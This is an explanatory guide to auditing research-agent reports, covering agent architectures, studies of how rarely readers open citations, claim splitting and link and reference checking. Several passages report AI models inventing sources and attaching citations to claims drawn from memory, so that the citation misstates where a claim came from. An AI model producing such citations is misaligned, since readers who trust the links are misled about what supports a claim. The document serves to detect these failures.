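# How to verify claims produced by autonomous research agents when readers skip the sources

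## What research agents produce and what verifying it means

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads many pages and writes a long report with citations, with little human direction. Companies often sell these systems as "deep research". The citations let readers check each statement against its source, but few readers open them, and checking a long report by hand uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Much of the checking therefore has to be done by other software, by a person who checks only some of the statements, or by ordinary readers using tools that make it easy enough. Whoever does it needs to know what to look for, because several things are easy to mix up.

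Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use the phrase more broadly in *Autonomous Research Agents*, to cover any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. These include "AI scientists", which run experiments and write papers about the results. Deep-research agents work from documents that other people wrote, so a checker can start from those.

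### How a research agent works

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the simplest research agent as needing three tools: one to search, one to fetch a page and one to stop. A search returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text, while a fetch returns the whole page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it has a pool of evidence, then writes the report from the question and that evidence. A snippet is weak support for a claim, so a checker will sometimes want to know whether the agent fetched the full page.

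*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides the same loop into finer steps. At each step, the agent chooses to plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize, then updates a "research state" that holds the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate notes. Searching and reading bring in outside text, while the other actions produce the agent's own text. Later steps draw on both, so a sentence in the final report may rest on a web page, the agent's note about a web page, or a summary of several notes.

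Many systems divide these steps among several models. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, analyzed three of them, including MS-Agent and Nvidia's AI-Q, which in May 2026 held the top two places among open-source systems on a leading benchmark. In both, a searcher compresses the retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher uses these to write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. AI-Q has a separate planner for the outline. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before any search, and a reporter drafts one chapter at a time.

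The models behind these roles differ considerably in strength. MS-Agent runs its searcher on GPT-5 nano, its reporter on GPT-5 mini and its orchestrator on the full GPT-5. AI-Q uses a frontier model for planning and orchestration and a small open model for the researcher's notes. The strongest model in such a system may therefore write about a page using only a weaker model's notes, and every handover can introduce errors.

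Citations pass through the same steps. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which reader agents extract information from pages and an aggregator merges it into a "mini-report" for each task. The orchestrator checks what is still missing and either issues new tasks or calls the writer. The writer turns the identifiers in the mini-reports into a single bibliography only at the end.

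At the end of 2026, most of the big AI companies offer a research agent. ChatGPT users can edit the research plan before work begins and limit the search to chosen websites, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The report comes with a list of sources and a history of the agent's activity. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes a similar mode for paying customers, in which successive searches build on each other. Microsoft is previewing a version of its Researcher agent in which GPT drafts the report and Claude reviews it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also covers Perplexity, Elicit and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, and finds that such agents increasingly follow the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

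Research agents are cheap compared with human researchers. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3, while a heavier one using Deep Research Max may take 160 searches and cost $3 to $7. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes. Google also recommends that users review the citations to verify the sources, which is the slower part of the work.

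### Five questions to ask of a report

Suppose a town council asks a research agent whether to paint its school roofs white, and the agent's report contains the paragraph below. The town, paragraph, sources and figures are all invented.

> White roofs keep schools cooler in summer. The Port Alder trial report found that classrooms were on average 2 °C cooler after painting. Ruiz and Hammond's paper "Reflective Roofs after Five Years" found that most of the effect remained after five years. Fresh white paint reflects about 80 percent of sunlight, according to the national building institute's handbook. BrightCoat's guide to school roofs puts the payback time at four years.

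It makes sense to check first whether a source exists, because an invented paper has no text against which to judge support. The paper by Ruiz and Hammond that the agent cited does not exist. The agent read a real paper by Ruiz and Haddad, which is sound and does report that most of the cooling remained after five years. But the agent garbled the names and title in the reference, so a reader who looks for the paper finds nothing.

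Verifying a claim includes checking that the source supports it. The Port Alder report is real and a good source for the question, and the agent took the figure of 2 °C from it. But that figure is the drop on the top floor, and the average drop across all classrooms was 0.7 °C. A checker who only searched the report for "2 °C" would find it and pass the claim.

An agent may cite a source that it didn't use to produce the claim. Here, the handbook exists, contains the figure of 80 percent and is the right place to look it up, but the model recalled the figure from its training and picked the handbook afterwards because it matched. Readers can't tell this from the finished sentence.

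Verifying a claim includes checking whether its source is suitable. The agent correctly reported the four-year payback time from BrightCoat's guide, but BrightCoat sells roof paint and benefits if buyers expect a quick payback. The number may be right, though a council about to spend public money should want it from someone with less to gain.

An editor could repair all four citations and the paragraph would still mislead the council, because the report leaves out a relevant study that the agent opened during its searches. In that study, from a town with the same climate, schools with white roofs paid more for heating in winter than they saved on cooling in summer. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats retrieving relevant evidence and then making too little use of it as a distinct type of failure. Checking the citations one by one will not uncover the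 omission, because none of them leads to the missing study.

These questions also differ in what a checker must have at hand to answer them.

| Question | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The reference and a way to look it up |
| Does it support the claim? | The claim and the text of the source |
| Did the agent use it? | Records of the agent's work, or the means to run it again |
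| Is it suitable? | The user's question and knowledge of where the source comes from |
| What is missing? | Evidence that the report does not cite |

### Support and source use

Researchers have been arguing about cases like the handbook since at least 2024, when *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* treated a causal link between the cited text and the answer as a basic condition of a faithful citation. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from passages that a search has just supplied. Definitions of faithfulness still vary. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the claim and influenced it. Hirsch and colleagues call a sentence faithful if the material the agent received supports it. Because "citation faithfulness" can refer to either support or source use, it is safer to use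 those two terms instead.

A finished report does not show whether the model used its sources. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can write identical text whether it took the information from a document or from memory, and addresses this by examining the model's internal workings. Abbas and colleagues changed the source text instead. They had a model answer a question from retrieved passages, then picked a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it reported the false value, and on memory if it still gave the original.

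Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that this test could decide came from memory. Within one model family, the rate tended to rise with model size. In the four models that cited reliably, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, much like the claims from the passages. The percentages depend on the test's design. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away, presumably because an absurd date was easier to reject. The models were also small and answered single questions from a handful of passages, which is very different from the work of a research agent that has run 80 searches.

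Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether they could change which passage a model cites. They copied four consecutive words from a model's own sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, then ran the model again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the words were added to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved to the planted words in this way for 52 of 371 claims on one set of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 25 of 864 on a set based on other web text. The model was again a small one. Still, a citation that changes while the answer stays the same is evidence against the idea that the citation records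 where the answer came from.

A reader who only wants to know how much sunlight white paint reflects can check the figure in the handbook and need not care how it got into the report. Abbas and colleagues are stricter, and hold that a passage which merely agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks confirmatory power. That seems too strong for a settled fact in a standard reference work, but it is a serious worry where sources disagree. A model that starts from a remembered figure and looks for a match will often find one, and readers then never see the pages that contradict it. A support check passes such a claim, even though a fair reading of all the pages would have left it in doubt.

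### Support and truth

Neither support nor source use makes a claim true, and a claim can be true without support. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues happens to show both. Suppose the original passages give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the experimenters change it to 1960. A model that answers 1960 and cites the edited passage has made a supported but false claim, while one that answers 1932 and cites the same passage has made a true but unsupported claim.

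Outside the laboratory, a claim supported by its source can still be false for ordinary reasons. The source may contain a mistake or have gone out of date. An agent can then mislead readers even when it reports the source accurately. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* makes this point in its subtitle, "Misleading Knowledge Induces False Conclusions".

Agents can just as easily produce true claims that their citations do not support. An agent may attach the wrong page to a correct statement, or write something correct from memory and cite a page on a related subject. In their audit of agents, Zhan and colleagues call a claim a fabrication if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and a misattribution if the cited document does not support it but another retrieved document does. In their test of Google's agent, each type made up about 11% of claims. A misattributed claim may need only a different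 citation. A fabricated claim can also be true, because the label means only that the agent retrieved no evidence for it.

Readers want to know what is true, but checkers put much of their effort into whether a source supports a claim, because anyone who has both texts can judge that. Truth is rarely as easy to test. Ding and colleagues point to formal mathematics as the clearest exception, because a program called a proof assistant can accept or reject each proof mechanically. Nothing similar exists for a claim about classroom temperatures in Port Alder, so a checker has to assess its truth indirectly, by asking whether the source supports it, whether the source deserves trust on this question, and whether other evidence contradicts it.

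### The example report

Suppose a hypothetical report contains 100 claims, each with one citation, and 20 of the cited sources do not support their claims. The reader does not know that number, and all 100 citations look alike.

A share of one in five is plausible. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, fabricated and misattributed claims together made up 22% to 32% of all claims, depending on the agent. The researchers chose questions to provoke such failures and also counted claims the agents made while working toward the final report, so the share may well be lower in reports on everyday questions.

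In the example, a perfect checker would find an unsupported-citation rate of 20%. That rate doesn't show how many of the 100 claims are false, since some of the 20 may be true and some of the other 80 may be false.

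## How readers treat citations

A reader can find the 20 unsupported citations in the example report only by opening the sources. Several research teams have measured how often people open sources, mostly for search summaries and short chatbot answers, and the rates are low. Citations also make people trust an answer more, even when the links are useless.

### How often people open sources

The best data on everyday behavior come from Google searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025, using software they had agreed to install. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the summary Google often places at the top of its results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages, and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages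 without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

These figures are approximate. The researchers reran the searches in April, so some summaries may differ from those people saw in March. They also counted clicks only on the first three sources in each summary. Searches that trigger a summary tend to be longer and phrased as questions. The gap between 8% and 15% remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for each person's habits, but they did not run an experiment and make no claim about cause. People usually click an ordinary result to get an answer, not to check one they already have. The 1% figure is closer to a measure of verification, though many of these searches probably needed none. The median summary was only 67 words, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*.

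People look at sources more often in experiments, though still in a minority of cases. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates question nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students hovered over and clicked references most often on ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the students rarely looked at the references even though their task was to judge accuracy.

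Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from an AI system. Four of the answers came with links. Participants opened at least one link in about 26% of these cases, but 189 people never opened any, while 45 did so all four times. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people who were asked to think aloud while using ChatGPT clicked sources at a rate of 64%. The two studies differed in several ways, but people may well check sources more often when a researcher is listening.

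Checking seems to be largely a matter of habit. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the pages that 199 people opened while answering six difficult questions with a chatbot's help. Of these participants, 82 consulted ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. Participants probably checked more than they would at home, because each question came with a web search button and they knew a browser extension was recording their visits. Even so, they almost never followed the chatbot's links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. Instead they ran new searches, which may show whether an answer is true but not whether the cited page supports it.

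People describe themselves as more careful than the click data suggest. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least once a month, about 95% said they verify chatbot answers at least some of the time (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say this, and many people check by searching elsewhere.

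### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether readers respond to what a citation contains or just to its presence. They recruited 303 people online and invited each to ask ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. They randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a numeral that showed a web address when participants moved the mouse over it. Some participants got addresses that a Google search had found for the text of the answer. Others got unrelated addresses left over from earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

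Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Their figures imply that random citations raised it by about 0.13 points.

The researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. The rise was small, at 0.13 on a ten-point scale, and they report no separate test of it. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

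*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides firmer support from a larger experiment, which showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults search results on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. For people who saw AI summaries, adding reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the text. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect varied by topic and, in separate analyses, was statistically significant for only three of the nine. Still, the overall result suggests that many readers take the presence of a citation as a sign of quality, which is a problem if developers train agents on readers' ratings.

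Ding, Facciani and colleagues also recorded how often participants checked citations. Participants checked them in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. A check meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the source's address, so the 10% doesn't show how often people read a source. Participants tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked.

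The link between checking citations and lower trust does not show that checking causes distrust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues randomly assigned who saw citations, but participants chose when to check them, and a person who already doubts an answer has more reason to check. The researchers favor this explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone involves not monitoring them.

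The researchers compared ratings on the three questions before each check with ratings on the three after it, and found no significant change. This gives no clear sign that irrelevant addresses reduced people's confidence in the chatbot, but with so few checks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest change. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted the AI results more clicked more but spent less time on them. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign who checks.

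### What happens when people check

Opening a source helps readers, but often not enough to correct an AI's wrong answer. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, and made the AI's answer wrong half the time. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. When the AI was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who open links.

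The researchers did assign the links at random, so the effect of the links is clearer. Adding links to a bare answer cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%.

Each question had two possible answers, so the 37.0% figure means that people who opened a source still chose the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. The study does not establish why, but they may have opened only one of the three links, or skimmed the page and missed the relevant figure. An explanation also seems to make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 31.8% of the time if it gave only links, and 23.1% if it also gave an explanation. Research reports consist largely of explanation, so their readers will usually have read a fluent argument for a claim before they see the source.

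Yazan and colleagues found that the number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly, though consulting other AI tools did. This is probably partly because of the questions they chose. Web sources conflict on these questions, and the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results, so someone who searched for confirmation could easily find the same mistake. When asked which country has the most forest per person, for example, the chatbot sometimes said French Guiana, which is part of France.

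General suspicion does not replace careful checking. In the same experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

### Informing readers who never click

If most readers will not open the sources, the report could mark which claims to doubt. One approach is a factuality indicator, a label, percentage or source icon shown with an answer and meant to help people judge its accuracy. Warren and colleagues tested five kinds on 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with one of the indicators or none.

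The effects were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the label affected their judgment about as much as whether the answer was correct. The labels influenced people even though they carried no information, since the researchers had put high and low labels on right and wrong answers alike. Differences between the indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, but readers of research reports seldom learn this.

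Readers may also misunderstand what an indicator measures. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, which would give her a reason not to check it herself. A label that named the check performed, such as "software compared this claim with the cited page", would make these misunderstandings less likely.

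Li and Aral tested highlighting that marked the model's low-confidence text in orange and its high-confidence text in green. Highlighting lowered trust even when it included both colors, but people who saw it clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw plain AI summaries.

Readers catch a few of the errors that are visible in the text itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Differences between the questions may account for part of the gap, because the researchers did not introduce the contradictions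 deliberately.

A quoted passage beside the claim would put the evidence where the reader is already looking. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts to links because excerpts took less effort to check. If the Port Alder trial's sentence about top-floor classrooms appeared next to the claim about white roofs, an attentive reader could see the mismatch without opening the source.

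However, an agent could quote only the words "2 °C cooler after painting", which would make a bad citation look better. The experiments described here did not measure whether excerpts help readers catch unsupported claims, so the case for excerpts rests mainly on this reasoning and on what users say they like.

### Evidence from long reports

A 67-word search summary or a three-sentence chatbot answer is a poor guide to how readers treat citations in a report with 100 of them. Someone who orders a long report may have more at stake and be more willing to open sources, but they also face far more sources and a longer argument that may persuade them before they open any.

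Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) provide some of the closest evidence on how readers treat citations in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. They analyzed logs from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI, for users who agreed to share their data between February and August 2025. One of Asta's tools writes a literature report in several sections. Clicking a citation opens a card within the report that shows excerpts from the paper supporting the surrounding claim.

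People clicked on this evidence at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first. This is a relative increase, so the rate may have been low throughout, but it suggests that some people learn to use the evidence when it is only one click away. The median session lasted eight minutes, and the tool typically took about two minutes to produce a report, so few users can have checked many claims in one sitting. About half of users returned to earlier reports.

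Users also skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in 52% of reports. Many readers will therefore miss a general warning at the top of a report, so a warning about a particular claim belongs next to that claim.

Asta is a tool for scientific research, so its users may be more careful than most people. But in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. The sample is small, and people may underreport a habit that reflects badly on them.

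*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of 14 models as research agents, warns that users may trust a report too much because its links work and lead to pages on the right topic, even where the facts do not hold up. Someone who only hovers over a citation to see the address, as participants did in the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, would learn little about whether the facts hold up.

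### When skipping sources is reasonable

Nobody can check everything. Ding, Facciani and colleagues give the example of a customer who lets a mechanic repair a car unsupervised, which is sensible if the mechanic has done good work before and a bad repair would soon show. Errors in research reports often don't show up soon. If the council paints its roofs and the classrooms are only slightly cooler, it may never trace the disappointing result to a misread trial, so it can't learn how far to trust the next report.

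Skipping a source is easier to justify when little depends on the claim, or when the reader knows the subject well enough to notice a mistake. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said they double-check AI answers when the subject is important or high-stakes. The behavior that Yazan and colleagues recorded looks less selective, since most participants checked ordinary web pages for either all six questions or none. But the questions were all trivia, so participants had little reason to treat one differently from another.

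For a long report, checking a few citations is a reasonable compromise. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening a source was associated with about one extra minute per question, and at that rate 100 citations would take more than an hour and a half. A reader who opens ten of the example report's citations at random will, on average, open two of the 20 that lack support. A reader who recognizes both knows that the report needs more work, but not where the other 18 are.

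Readers can also reasonably skip a source if someone competent has already checked it, but they often assume this when nobody has. Of the 30 peer reviewers who answered the *GhostCite* survey, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they reviewed. When authors leave the checking to reviewers, and readers leave it to both, a reference may go unchecked.

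## Splitting a report into claims and confirming that its sources exist

An audit of a research report starts by listing the report's claims, pairing each with its cited source, and then confirming that those sources exist. Software can do most of this. The way an auditor splits the text into claims can change the measured error rate threefold, and any claim missing from the list won't be checked later.

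### Deciding which sentences need a citation

The simplest method treats each sentence as one claim. *Cited but Not Verified* does this with a program that finds sentence boundaries and citation marks without a language model, so the same report always produces the same list of claims.

Some sentences, such as questions, opinions and advice, contain no factual claim to check. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had three annotators label sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and 63% of the final sample contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the annotators was only 0.44 when they began practicing, but it had reached 0.72 by the last round. A bullet point such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" is hard to label because it may be advice or a report of what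 a company did, depending on the line that introduces the list.

A practical rule is to require a citation for any statement that a reader could look up and might reasonably doubt. A summary sentence can share the citations of the claims it repeats. A conclusion that the agent reached by itself needs citations for the claims that support it.

Filtering out sentences that make no checkable claim affects every percentage that follows. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the checkable claims in answers to 222 clinical questions. This filter kept 658 of the 674 sentences that Claude Opus 5 wrote, but only 345 of 792 from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's citation rate would have been much lower if the researchers had divided its cited claims by all its sentences.

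### Matching citations to sentences

Writers often put one citation at the end of a passage. *Cited but Not Verified* assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Zhang and colleagues instead limit each citation to a fixed number of preceding claim sentences, and never count sentences before the previous citation. With a limit of one sentence, 49.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had a citation. With a limit of three, the share rose to 83.5% for the same answers, partly because the model sometimes put all its citations at the end. The limit hardly mattered for most newer models because they cite nearly every sentence.

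A generous rule for matching citations to claims can create pairs that the writer never intended. If a paragraph about the Port Alder trial also contains an uncited sentence about paint prices, the rule may assign the trial to that sentence. The support check will then report a bad citation when the actual problem is a missing one. An auditor can separate these problems by stating the rule and reporting both the share of claims with no citation and the unsupported-citation rate among the rest.

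Some citations come before the sentence they cover. Hirsch and colleagues told their annotators to look for a sentence's citation in earlier sentences and paragraphs, and in the list of sources at the end. A program that assigns citations only to the text before them will miss citations that come before the sentence they cover.

A sentence may also have several citations, each for a different part. *Cited but Not Verified* scores each pair of sentence and source separately, so two sources that each support half a sentence can both fail. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, lets sources support a claim jointly and labels a source "partial" if it supports only one component of the claim.

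### How finely to split

Suppose the council's report also contains this invented sentence, with one citation to the trial report:

> In the Port Alder trial, white roofs made classrooms 2 °C cooler on average and cut electricity use by 9 percent, because the air conditioning ran for fewer hours.

It contains two numbers and a causal claim, which an auditor could separate like this:

| Claim | What the trial report contains | Supported? |
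|---|---|---|
| Classrooms were 2 °C cooler on average | 2 °C on the top floor, 0.7 °C on average | No |
| Electricity use fell by 9 percent | The same figure | Yes |
| Electricity use fell because the air conditioning ran for fewer hours | Fewer hours, but the schools also replaced their lights, and the report does not separate the effects | No |

The sentence has an error rate of 100% when checked as a single claim and 67% when split into three. A careless splitter might shorten the last part to "the air conditioning ran for fewer hours", which the trial report supports, and the rate would fall to 33%.

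The same effect applies to a whole report. Suppose each of the 100 claims in the example report is a sentence that splits into three parts, and each of the 20 bad sentences contains one bad part. Splitting the sentences lowers the error rate from 20% to 6.7% (20 in 300), even though the report contains the same 20 errors.

Anyone comparing two agents should use the same splitter for both. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran several splitters on the same chatbot answers, one produced nearly four times as many claims as another. They also point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a claim about California's ban on plastic bags can be reduced to "California exists". Trivial claims like this almost always pass verification and make a report look more accurate.

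*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes a compromise between checking a sentence as a single claim and splitting it into isolated ones. Its example is a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. If a checker treats this as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. If a splitter keeps only the population, the checker may compare it with a figure for another year or territory. TriQua keeps the population as the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker receives all three together but marks each one separately, so a wrong year makes only one of the three fail.

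TriQua's scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT were slightly closer to human scores than those of two rival methods. With the main model, its average error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for the rival methods. The human scores also counted small facts, which favors methods that count in a similar way.

To judge a whole sentence, an auditor must combine the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a strict rule, under which one refuted part refutes the sentence and one uncertain part leaves it uncertain. It reports that splitting improved the accuracy of automated checks on five test sets by 0.2 to 25.8 percentage points, with the largest gain on complex scientific claims. But the paper also describes a majority vote, which would pass a sentence with one false part in three, so it is unclear which rule produced the gains. *SoK* (2026), a survey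 of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed, because splitting can add noise that outweighs the benefit.

Given this evidence, it seems sensible to start with sentences and split only those that make several claims, such as one with two figures.

### What splitting can lose

Splitters often drop the words that limit a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supported government regulation. A splitter may shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find that Smith opposes regulating AI and wrongly mark the claim false.

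To see how often missing context changes the verdict, they restored it and checked both versions of each claim against web searches. For each of the four splitters they tested, the two verdicts conflicted on roughly one claim in eight. An audit that reads only the cited source should avoid some of these conflicts, because it will not bring in evidence from another setting.

A splitter can also leave out claims. The most cautious of the four missed 44% of the checkable details in the sentences, while the others missed 8% to 13%.

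Splitting a sentence into claims can also easily drop a comparison. "Schools with white roofs stayed cooler than schools with new insulation" may become "schools with white roofs stayed cool", which a source can support without mentioning insulation.

The agent may also draw a conclusion that no single source contains. For example, it might combine the electricity saving from the trial with a paint price from BrightCoat and conclude that the town would recover its costs in six years. If the splitter lists only the saving and the price, both may pass, but nobody tests the reasoning that connects them.

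The order of facts can also mislead readers, and checking facts one by one cannot expose a false order when every fact is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that the text implied false causes. They tested FActScore, which splits a text and checks each fact separately. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, FActScore scored 50.5%, while GPT-4o mini scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text. Newer models would probably do better with the whole text.

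Later steps cannot repair such losses because they work from the list of claims. A checker that receives "schools with white roofs stayed cool" has no reason to look for insulation. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reduces the risk by requiring every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in at least one claim. One version also rechecks each claim with the full original statement in view. However, *SoK* found no criterion in the literature it surveyed that guarantees splitting preserves truth. An auditor should therefore store the original sentence beside each claim, and keep comparisons, causal claims and conclusions whole.

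### Checking links

Links in a report can have several problems. A dead link points to a page that no longer exists. A blocked page exists, but the site rejects automated visitors or requires payment. A changed page loads, but its text differs from what the agent read. An invented source never existed. A program that only counts failed links can't distinguish invented sources from dead or blocked pages, and it misses changed pages because they load without an error.

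*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a program to separate most of these cases. The program requests each page and records any error or failed connection. It sets aside error code 403, which usually means that the site is blocking automated visitors. It then looks up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the link is dead. Otherwise, the researchers count it as invented.

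They applied this to about 23,000 links that ten models and agents gave when answering 100 research questions. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links did not resolve, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% appeared to be invented. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Did not resolve | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
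| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Invented links and dead links may need different fixes. An agent that cites many dead links probably found them in an outdated search index, while one that invents links needs a rule that it may cite only pages it has opened.

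The two deep-research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that only had a search tool. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight search models, so the data do not show that deep research in general leads to more invented links. All ten systems are also now well behind the newest ones.

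Rao and colleagues also tested three somewhat newer models on questions from 32 fields. About 8.2% of 168,021 links did not resolve, with rates from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The researchers did not report how many of the failed links the models had invented.

Blocked pages are common enough to distort an audit. In this second test, they accounted for 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links, and most were on academic publishers' sites. *Cited but Not Verified* counts blocked pages as failures but still found that nearly all links from leading models worked. *CompareDR* instructs its checker not to treat failure to obtain a page as evidence against the claim.

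Rao and colleagues reopened a sample of unclear links in a real browser. Of the 383 that had returned code 403, 99.7% led to sites that were still running, but 84% showed only a paywall or another barrier. A site that blocks all automated visitors may also return 403 for a made-up address. A blocked page therefore remains unconfirmed until a person opens it or a database lists the work.

The researchers call their rates of invented links conservative. The true rates could be higher, because some links to blocked pages may be invented. But the method also counts a dead page as invented if the archive never saved it, and the archive lacks many real pages, so the true rates could also be lower. It is safer to treat the rates as estimates than as minimums.

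*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an agent that correctly stated that Synopsys was acquiring Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a link that did not work and had no archived copy. The researchers concluded that the page had never existed. That is likely, but the lack of an archived copy does not prove it.

If a page has changed, the checker needs a copy from around the time the agent read it, which the archive may not have. This problem predates research agents. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jonathan Zittrain and two coauthors, which found that half of the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the material originally cited.

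Agents can also check links before they deliver a report. Rao and colleagues gave three models urlhealth, a small program that tests links and consults the archive. On 435 questions, the share of links that did not resolve fell from 4.9–16.0%, depending on the model, to under 1% for all three. The weaker GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so some replacements may load but not support the claim.

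### Looking up references

To confirm that a cited paper or book exists, an auditor usually extracts the title, authors and year from the reference, searches for the title in a bibliographic database such as OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, and compares the authors and year with the database record. The comparison should allow for different spellings of a name, or a preprint that later appeared in a journal under another year.

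If a search for the title finds nothing, a search by author and subject may find a real work that the reference garbled. For the council's report, searching for Ruiz and reflective roofs could lead to the real paper by Ruiz and Haddad.

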